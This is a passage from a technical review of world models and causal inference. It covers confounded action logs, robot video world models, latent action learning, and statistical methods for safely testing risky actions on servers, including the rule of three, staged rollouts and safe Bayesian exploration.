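The two lines share P(s) and P(y | s, a), so both datasets help determine them. Only the first contains P(a | s), because only the other agent could respond to the hidden state. The agent plans with the second line, which is the back-door formula with an inferred confounder.

For the servers, a model with a two-valued latent state has seven unknowns: the share of faulty servers, two restart rates and four outage risks. The log supplies three independent frequencies and the trial two, so the data fit many different combinations of values equally well. This doesn't matter for the average effect if the trial is large, because every combination that fits has to reproduce the trial's results.

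If the trial is small, the log can rule out some effects that the trial leaves possible. On its own, the log limits the outage risk under inaction to between 0.052 and 0.312. A trial with ten incidents per arm might give a 95% interval reaching up to 0.45, and the log would exclude the part above 0.312. With 200 incidents per arm, the interval runs from about 0.145 to 0.255, so the log excludes nothing. Jung and Yang point out the same restriction in a method by Zhang and Bareinboim, which applies such limits directly when choosing between actions.

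The limits also widen for longer plans. For a fixed sequence of actions, their width is 1 minus the share of recordings that contain the whole sequence. If the other agent took each planned step half of the time, only about one recording in 1,000 would contain a whole ten-step plan, and the limits would exclude almost nothing. Gasse and colleagues tested their method only on small synthetic problems. The method assumes that the hidden conditions are equally common in both datasets and that the latent state has enough values to represent them.

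### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Developers of robot world models also combine a large passive dataset with a small one that includes actions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on over a million hours of internet video without action data. The model sees a video with parts hidden and predicts an internal representation of those parts rather than their pixels. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

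The researchers then froze this encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The network predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and an action. The system plans by searching for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. It carries out the first action, then plans again.

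In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it achieved the following success rates over 20 trials per task. The comparison is with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
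| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Picking up and placing objects has a higher success rate than grasping alone, perhaps because the system received images of two intermediate goals. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The table doesn't show how much the internet video contributed, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in many other ways.

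*Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the contributions more clearly. The researchers adapted MiniMax H3, a 33-billion-parameter video generator, to predict the results of robot actions. They froze the original model and trained additional parameters, equal to 0.34% of its size, on about 65 hours of robot video. In each layer, a small matrix converts the robot's command into an adjustment to the layer's existing settings. The matrices start at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves like the original.

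They scored the predictions on recordings from the WorldOracle benchmark, which compares predicted videos with what real robots did. The scores, out of 100, rose with each addition:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original video generator | 24.5 |
| Trained on robot video without actions | 38.7 |
| Actions added | 52.7 |
| Training concentrated on the early stages of generation | 61.2 |
| End of each predicted clip passed to the next | 63.3 |

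Robot video without actions accounts for 14 points, and adding the actions accounts for another 14. The next gain came from concentrating training on the stages where a video generator sets layout and movement, before it adds detail. Adding actions helped most when a robot policy had chosen them, raising the score in those cases from 38.0 to 64.4. A human operator usually completes the task, so a model can often predict the outcome without being given the actions, but a policy's behaviour is probably harder to predict.

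### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Most video comes without action labels, so some researchers try to infer the actions. A latent action model has two parts. An inverse model takes two successive frames, o and o′, and summarises the change between them as a latent action z. A forward model then reconstructs o′ from o and z. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real o′.

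This objective does not distinguish the robot or person who is acting from the rest of the scene. If someone walks past in the background, the forward model can get their new position only from z, because that position appears only in o′. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for a linear version of the model that when the background varies in every direction of the picture, every latent action that minimises the error depends on the next background.

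Making z smaller doesn't solve the problem. The linear model behaves like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Suppose the robot's movements contribute a variance of 1 to the changes in the picture and the background contributes 4. If z is a single number, encoding the background leaves an error of 1 and encoding the robot's movements leaves an error of 4, so the model minimises its error by encoding the background.

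Lee and colleagues looked for this leak in LAPA, an existing latent action model, using pairs of robot videos that showed the same movement with different arms. They inferred z from the first frame of one video and the next frame of the other, then applied it to the first frame. The predicted frame showed the arm from the other video, so the latent action had carried over part of the picture along with the movement. The prediction's squared error against the frame that should have followed was about five times that of a normal reconstruction.

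In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on control. Their simulated walkers and runners move in front of changing background videos while the camera shakes. They improved an existing method so that a simple linear model could recover the true actions from its latent actions eight times more accurately, but this at most doubled performance on the tasks. Previous methods used labelled actions only at the end, to translate latent actions into real ones. When Nikulin and colleagues also used the labels while learning the latent actions, labels for 2.5% of the data improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. The resulting agents performed almost half as well as an imitator trained with every label.

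The labels help because a command such as "move left" is the same whatever happens in the background. Lee and colleagues express this as a bound:

average of ‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L + 3η

Here z and z̃ are the latent actions inferred from the same movement against two backgrounds, W translates latent actions into labels, L is the error in predicting the labels, and η measures how much the label depends on the background. For true actions, η is zero, so accurate label prediction forces the two translated latent actions to agree. The bound covers the whole latent action only if the label contains at least as many numbers as z. Nikulin and colleagues' latent actions had 8,192 numbers, far more than a simulated walker's commands contain, so the remaining dimensions could still encode the background.

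### Whether adding actions removes confounding

Labels ensure that the action input refers to the right thing, but a model can still predict consequences that the action doesn't cause. Suppose a traffic light outside the picture turns red, a driver brakes, and pedestrians start to cross. Even with a perfect label for braking, a model can learn that braking makes pedestrians cross. Lee and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, given the agent's own state, the recorded actions don't depend on the background.

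The robot data in the second stage of training are also observational, because a human operator chose the commands in response to the scene. Wang and colleagues describe the recorded commands as "concrete physical interventions", and each command did physically move a robot, but they are not interventions in the sense of do(a).

For example, suppose the camera image doesn't show whether a cup is between the gripper's fingers, but the operator can see it. The cup is in place half the time. The operator closes the gripper in 95% of those cases and in 5% of the others, and closing it on a cup that is in place succeeds 90% of the time. In the recordings, closing the gripper succeeds in 0.95 × 0.9 = 86% of cases. For a planner that has only the camera image, the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

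This differs from pooling the restart trial with the log because only the robot data count towards the training error in the second stage, so a million hours of video can't outweigh them directly. The video can still shape predictions wherever the robot data are sparse. Confounding in the robot data also remains, and its size depends on how much the operator knew that was missing from the model's inputs. It should be small for moving an arm through empty space, where the camera and the arm's position supply almost everything relevant, and larger for contact with objects.

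How an action is defined can add a related error. Assran and colleagues computed actions from the arm's measured movement between frames. If an object blocked the arm, the recorded action would be a small movement, even if the operator had commanded a large one. The action input would then contain part of the outcome, which a planner doesn't have before it acts. Wang and colleagues used the commands instead to prevent this.

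The WorldOracle leaderboard offers a partial test for confounding because it includes actions chosen by a robot policy as well as by human operators. If a model has learned the operators' private knowledge along with the effects of their actions, its predictions should get worse when a policy chooses the actions. All eleven models that Wang and colleagues list scored lower on the policy's actions than on the operators' for the same robot, with their own model falling from 73.5 to 64.3. But a policy may produce more failures or more unusual movements, which are harder to predict even without confounding.

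Randomised actions would separate these explanations. In the gripper example, closing the gripper 100 times in situations chosen without looking at the cup would estimate the 45% success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. An estimate like Jung and Yang's could then use predictions from the model trained on the operator's recordings. This would reduce the standard error to the extent that the camera image helps to predict success.

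## Running the experiments a predictor needs without causing harm

A robot that closes its gripper at random will at worst drop a cup. But the actions whose effects a reviewer most needs to predict are often too harmful to try at random, such as deleting customer records or cutting power to a data centre. People avoid these actions, so a predictor also has few recorded examples of them to learn from.

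### How many trials it takes

Suppose a company tries an action n times and sees no harm. If the true harm rate is π and the trials are independent, this happens with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and the approximation on the right holds for large n:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

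If none of n independent trials causes harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate at about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 30 harmless trials, the harm rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the rule's approximation gives 10%). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule to a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

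An action that does harm once in 1,000 trials would do harm three times, on average, in such a test of 3,000 trials. Even an action with half that rate would have only a 22% chance of doing no harm during the test, so an action has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial without harmful events does not show that an action is harmless, and recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If monitoring detects only half of all harm, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also requires independent trials. If a company restarts 3,000 servers in one quiet week, it learns little about restarts under heavy traffic.

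It can take far fewer trials to find out whether an action affects some part of a system at all. Song and Cai's method accepts a dependency between two modules after one matching response. Let q be the probability that the action occurs at a given opportunity, and r the probability that the system then detects the response. The chance of missing a dependency in N opportunities is (1 − qr)^N, which is at most e^(−Nqr). To find all E dependencies with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

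N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (qr)

opportunities for each. For 20 dependencies, 95% confidence and a detection rate of 0.8, this is about 75 if the agent takes the action 10% of the time, and about 7,500 if it does so 0.1% of the time. In both cases the agent actually performs the action about 7.5 times per dependency, so most of the 7,500 opportunities are spent waiting.

The number of trials is small only because the response is so easy to detect. For a single dependency whose response appears once in 1,000 tries, the formula gives about 3,000 trials, the same as the rule for harmless trials. The formula doesn't account for false dependencies. If an unrelated change has a 1% chance of looking like a response at each opportunity, the chance of at least one false match in 75 opportunities is 53%.

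### Logs, copies and reversible changes

The safest option is a natural experiment, which uses variation that already exists for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, found one in the logs of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When a machine stopped responding, Azure waited ten minutes before rebooting it. If the machine recovered on its own after four minutes, a five-minute wait would have been long enough and a three-minute wait would not. The log therefore had enough information to work out the result of any wait shorter than ten minutes, but not of longer ones.

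The researchers had less success with a program that sent each request to one of two servers at random. From its log, they estimated that sending every request to the faster server would give an average response time of 0.31 seconds. When they tried this, the server became overloaded and responses took 0.70 seconds on average, compared with 0.44 under random routing. Randomisation had removed the confounding, but the log contained almost no evidence about how the server performed under such a load, because random routing sends 20 requests in a row to a particular server only about once in a million times.

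Testers can try destructive actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and see which programs fail, but the copy often handles less traffic than the original. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. In a sandbox with a tenth of the traffic, emptying the cache would look harmless. Simulators are also limited because they contain only the causes their builders knew about.

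A small, reversible change to the live system avoids some of these problems. For example, instead of deleting old customer records, a company could hide them from its programs for a day and see what fails. This can reveal dependencies that nobody documented, but a one-day test would probably miss a report that runs once a month.

A small change can also stay below a threshold that a larger one would cross. If the system with the cache serves 2,000 requests per second, the database normally receives 200. Removing 5% of the cached items at random raises this to about 290, which the database can handle, but removing 10% raises it to about 380, which overloads it. Restoring the cache may not end the overload, because programs may keep resending their failed requests.

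### Randomising among acceptable actions

Microsoft has run experiments much like the coin-toss trial of restarts. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which Azure servers will fail and decides what to do about them. Previously, engineers used a fixed plan, so they couldn't tell whether another would have worked better. Levy and colleagues found it extremely hard to estimate an action's effects without trying it in production.

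Narya therefore randomises among plans that engineers have defined in advance. It may move customers' virtual machines to another server, restart the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines, or do nothing. A server that triggers the same prediction again during an experiment gets the same plan, because its results under two plans would not be independent. Narya counts interruptions from the moment of the decision, so that failures that happen before a slow action starts are counted against that action. It also counts interruptions on the servers that receive the migrated machines.

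A later version chooses each plan with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Engineers can forbid a plan for certain failures and set a minimum and maximum probability for each plan. They also limit how many servers in a cluster can stop accepting new virtual machines at once. In nine production experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed strategy, while an optimal strategy could have reduced them by 35%.

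These results apply to servers that Narya predicts will fail, so they don't show what happens when someone restarts a healthy one. They can also go out of date. Levy and colleagues describe how restarts may work well while most faults are temporary, then turn into a poor choice as permanent faults become more common.

### Staged rollout with a stopping rule

In a staged rollout, a company applies a new action to a growing share of its servers and stops if the harm exceeds a limit set in advance. The company can use the rule for harmless trials to help decide how fast to expand. After n trials without harm, the rate of harm could still be 3/n, so another n trials could cause three cases of harm on average, and 10n trials could cause 30.

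A stopping rule works better for common harms than for rare ones. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers* describes a trial designed to give a probiotic to 30 healthy adults for 56 days, with a report to a safety board after every ten participants. The stopping cut-offs for the whole group included 29 cases of fever and three of sepsis. The researchers assumed a normal sepsis rate of 2 in 10,000 per day, or 0.34 expected cases over 1,680 participant-days. If the probiotic made sepsis five times as likely, the trial would have only a 24% chance of reaching the sepsis cut-off. A fivefold increase in fever would almost certainly reach its cut-off.

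If the company starts with its least important servers, the early results may not apply to the rest. Choosing the servers for each stage at random solves this, but some effects appear only when the change is nearly complete. For example, sending an extra 1% of requests to the faster server would not have shown that sending all of them would overload it.

### Expanding from a known safe set

Safe exploration algorithms automate this kind of gradual expansion. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that aim for a safe final policy but may break safety limits while learning it. An influential example is SafeOpt, which begins with actions that someone already knows to be safe. According to *PACSBO* (2024), which builds on it, SafeOpt then repeats three steps:

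1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model gives an estimate and a margin of error for every action, including untried ones.
2. Treat an action as safe if even the pessimistic end of its range meets the safety limit.
3. Consider the safe actions that might be the best, along with those that might allow the safe set to grow, and try the one with the widest margin of error.

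A simpler rule shows why this can work. Suppose a server's timeout is 60 seconds, 1% of its requests fail, and the company will accept at most 5%. If the failure rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per second of timeout, every setting from 40 to 80 seconds is safe. The company tries 45 seconds and measures a failure rate of 1.5%. If we ignore measurement error, the company now knows that settings down to 27.5 seconds are safe too.

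The rule depends on the assumption that the failure rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each one-second change in the setting. If the rate can change by 0.5 points per second, up to 8.5% of requests could fail in the trial at 45 seconds. If the company cautiously assumes 5 points per second instead, no other whole-second setting qualifies and the exploration never starts.

SafeOpt has the same difficulty with a less intuitive number, an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm roughly measures how sharply the function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that too low a bound can easily lead to safety violations, while too high a bound can stop exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms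 are safe in practice if they rely on such a bound. LoSBO instead uses limits on measurement noise and on the function's rate of change, which engineers can judge more easily. *PACSBO* and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate the norm from data, but their guarantees depend on other assumptions.

Researchers have extended safe exploration to learned world models. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of models that fit the data and require a plan to be safe in all of them. They tested this in simulation and on real robots. If 5% of the plausible models predict harm, ten independent draws will miss all of them 60% of the time, and 50 draws will miss them 8% of the time. Models learned from the same confounded log may also all make the same wrong prediction. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*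 (2026) extends its guarantee to models that also learn costs and rewards, but requires the models' uncertainty estimates to be accurate.

All of these methods involve a circularity. The experiments are supposed to teach the model what actions do, yet the algorithm needs to know something about an untried action to decide whether it is safe to try. A limit on the rate of change is at least easier to justify than a full prediction, and engineers can sometimes derive one from a system's design. But such a limit helps little with a choice between discrete actions, such as restarting a server or reinstalling its operating system.

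Even the initial safe set can be wrong if it comes from observational records. The drug in the medical example looked safe in the records, but giving it to everyone would have caused deaths.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

If each trial carries a risk, it should teach as much as possible. Igoe and colleagues choose experiments by expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(p) − average of H(p after the result of x)

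Here p is the current probability that a hypothesis is true, and the average is over the possible results of experiment x, weighted by their probabilities. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when p is 0.5.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a log is equally likely to come from the first server company, where restarts prevent outages, or the second, where they cause them. Reading another log entry gives no information about which company it is, because the two companies' logs have the same frequencies. Restarting a server in a randomly chosen incident leads to an outage with probability 0.096 at the first company and 0.283 at the second, so the expected information gain is 0.043 bits. If the server is left alone instead, the probabilities are 0.20 at the first company and 0.070 at the second, and the expected gain is 0.027 bits. Restarting is more informative but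 has a higher average risk of an outage, 19% compared with 13.5%. Per expected outage, the two experiments give similar amounts of information (0.22 bits for restarting and 0.20 for leaving the server alone).

Igoe and colleagues tested this approach on biological hypotheses, each with 16 past experiments whose results were hidden at first. When their trained model chose the first experiment by calculating the expected gain, that experiment reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits. The reduction was at most 0.062 bits when a model picked an experiment directly, and 0.023 bits when the choice was random. A version of the trained model also measured these reductions, which may have favoured the method. Judged by the probability assigned to the correct answer, the method did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 picking experiments directly.

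The trained model did no better than the others when it picked experiments directly, so its better probabilities helped only when it calculated the gain from each experiment explicitly. The calculation ignores differences in how much harm experiments can do, which is reasonable for looking up old results but not for testing on live servers. It also relies on the predictor's own probabilities, so if the predictor gives a 100% probability that a restart will cause an outage, the calculated gain from testing a restart is zero.

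Analysts can use observational data to design an experiment without letting the data influence its conclusion, as they would if merged with the trial data. Rosenman and Owen (2021), in *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies*, use such data to decide how many people from each group a trial should include, with more from groups whose outcomes vary most. They tested this on a study of hormone therapy in which the observational data were misleading. In the randomised trial, 3.7% of treated women and 3.3% of the others developed coronary heart disease, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% in the observational data.

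Using a confounded log to design an experiment can make the experiment less efficient. In the restart trial, outcomes vary more without a restart, but in the log they appear to vary more after one. A designer relying on the log's outage rates would therefore restart 64% of the servers. The estimated effect would still be unbiased, but its variance would be 17% higher than with an equal split. Even the best possible split would lower the variance by only 2% compared with an equal split.

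Rosenman and Owen therefore limit how far the design can depart from an equal split, based on how much hidden confounding seems possible. This reduced the trial's error by up to 5.6% compared with an equal split. When they grouped the women by a characteristic unrelated to the disease, the method usually defaulted to an equal split.

### Whether causal structure can replace experiments

Building causal structure into a world model might reduce the need for experiments. Ghosh's July 2026 study offers a test of this idea. The study varied the share of random actions in demonstrations by several simulated agents. An algorithm inferred a causal graph from the demonstrations, and most of the models used the graph to decide which inputs mattered for each prediction.

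Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions under new policies, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But this correlation disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained with the same share of random actions. A model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph when both learned from the same data. Random actions improved both the graph and the predictions, which confounded the relationship between them.

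The graph did help when the agents could see only part of their surroundings. On a stretched version of one environment, the model with a graph had about half the error of the model without one. A wrong graph was worse than no graph. Deliberately corrupting the graph increased the median error in all six groups of environments, by factors of 1.16 to 17.9.

Training with random actions did not prepare the models for new layouts. When Ghosh rearranged the space, median error rose to 1.9 times its original level for models trained with 1% random actions, and to 5.3 times for those trained with 99%. These ratios compare each model with its own error on the original layout, so they don't mean that the models trained on more random actions made larger errors overall. Random actions also disrupted the cooperation that the training data needed to include, most visibly when two agents had to pass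 each other in a narrow corridor. Ghosh suggests targeted randomness instead, and advises against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

Other studies report larger benefits from structure. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) add a component that organises a model's internal variables into a causal graph. In one test, they changed the state of a simulated three-body system, and the model had to pick the resulting future from a set of candidates. Adding the component raised one model's accuracy from 11% to 41%. Across all 32 combinations of model and environment, accuracy on such questions rose in 21, fell in ten and stayed the same in one.

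Much of the gain may come from the training procedure rather than the causal component. In a separate comparison, a model scored 11.5% without the additions and 31% with them, but it still scored 27.7% when the researchers bypassed the causal component. Their proof that the method finds the right graph also assumes access to the simulator's true state during training, and nobody has that access for a server with a hidden fault.

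Song and Cai's agents completed 54.9% of tasks in a simulated retail service with their causal method, compared with 33.3% for a model that learned from sequences of events. A variant with causal structure but no intervention component completed 23.8%, less than the 38.1% completed by an agent with no world model. Success also depended on how the agents received the information, as highlighting the current goal in another test raised success from 45% to 75% without any change to the causal graph. In their synthetic system, the method recovered no dependencies correctly at first, but its accuracy improved as it received more evidence from interventions.

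These results suggest that finding a useful causal structure usually requires experiments. Even a perfect causal graph can be insufficient to predict the effect of an intervention. For the first server company, the graph would show that an unrecorded fault influences both restarts and outages. A reviewer would then know not to trust the log, but would still not know that the outage risk after an imposed restart is 0.096.

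A causal graph can make experiments safer by dividing a dangerous action into parts that can be tested separately. Suppose engineers want to know what would happen if they restarted ten servers at once. They could measure how much of the cache one restart empties, and separately test how many requests a copy of the database can handle. With a correct graph, they could calculate the combined effect without restarting all ten. The answer would be wrong if the graph omitted a connection, such as the link to a backup job that starts whenever several servers go down together.
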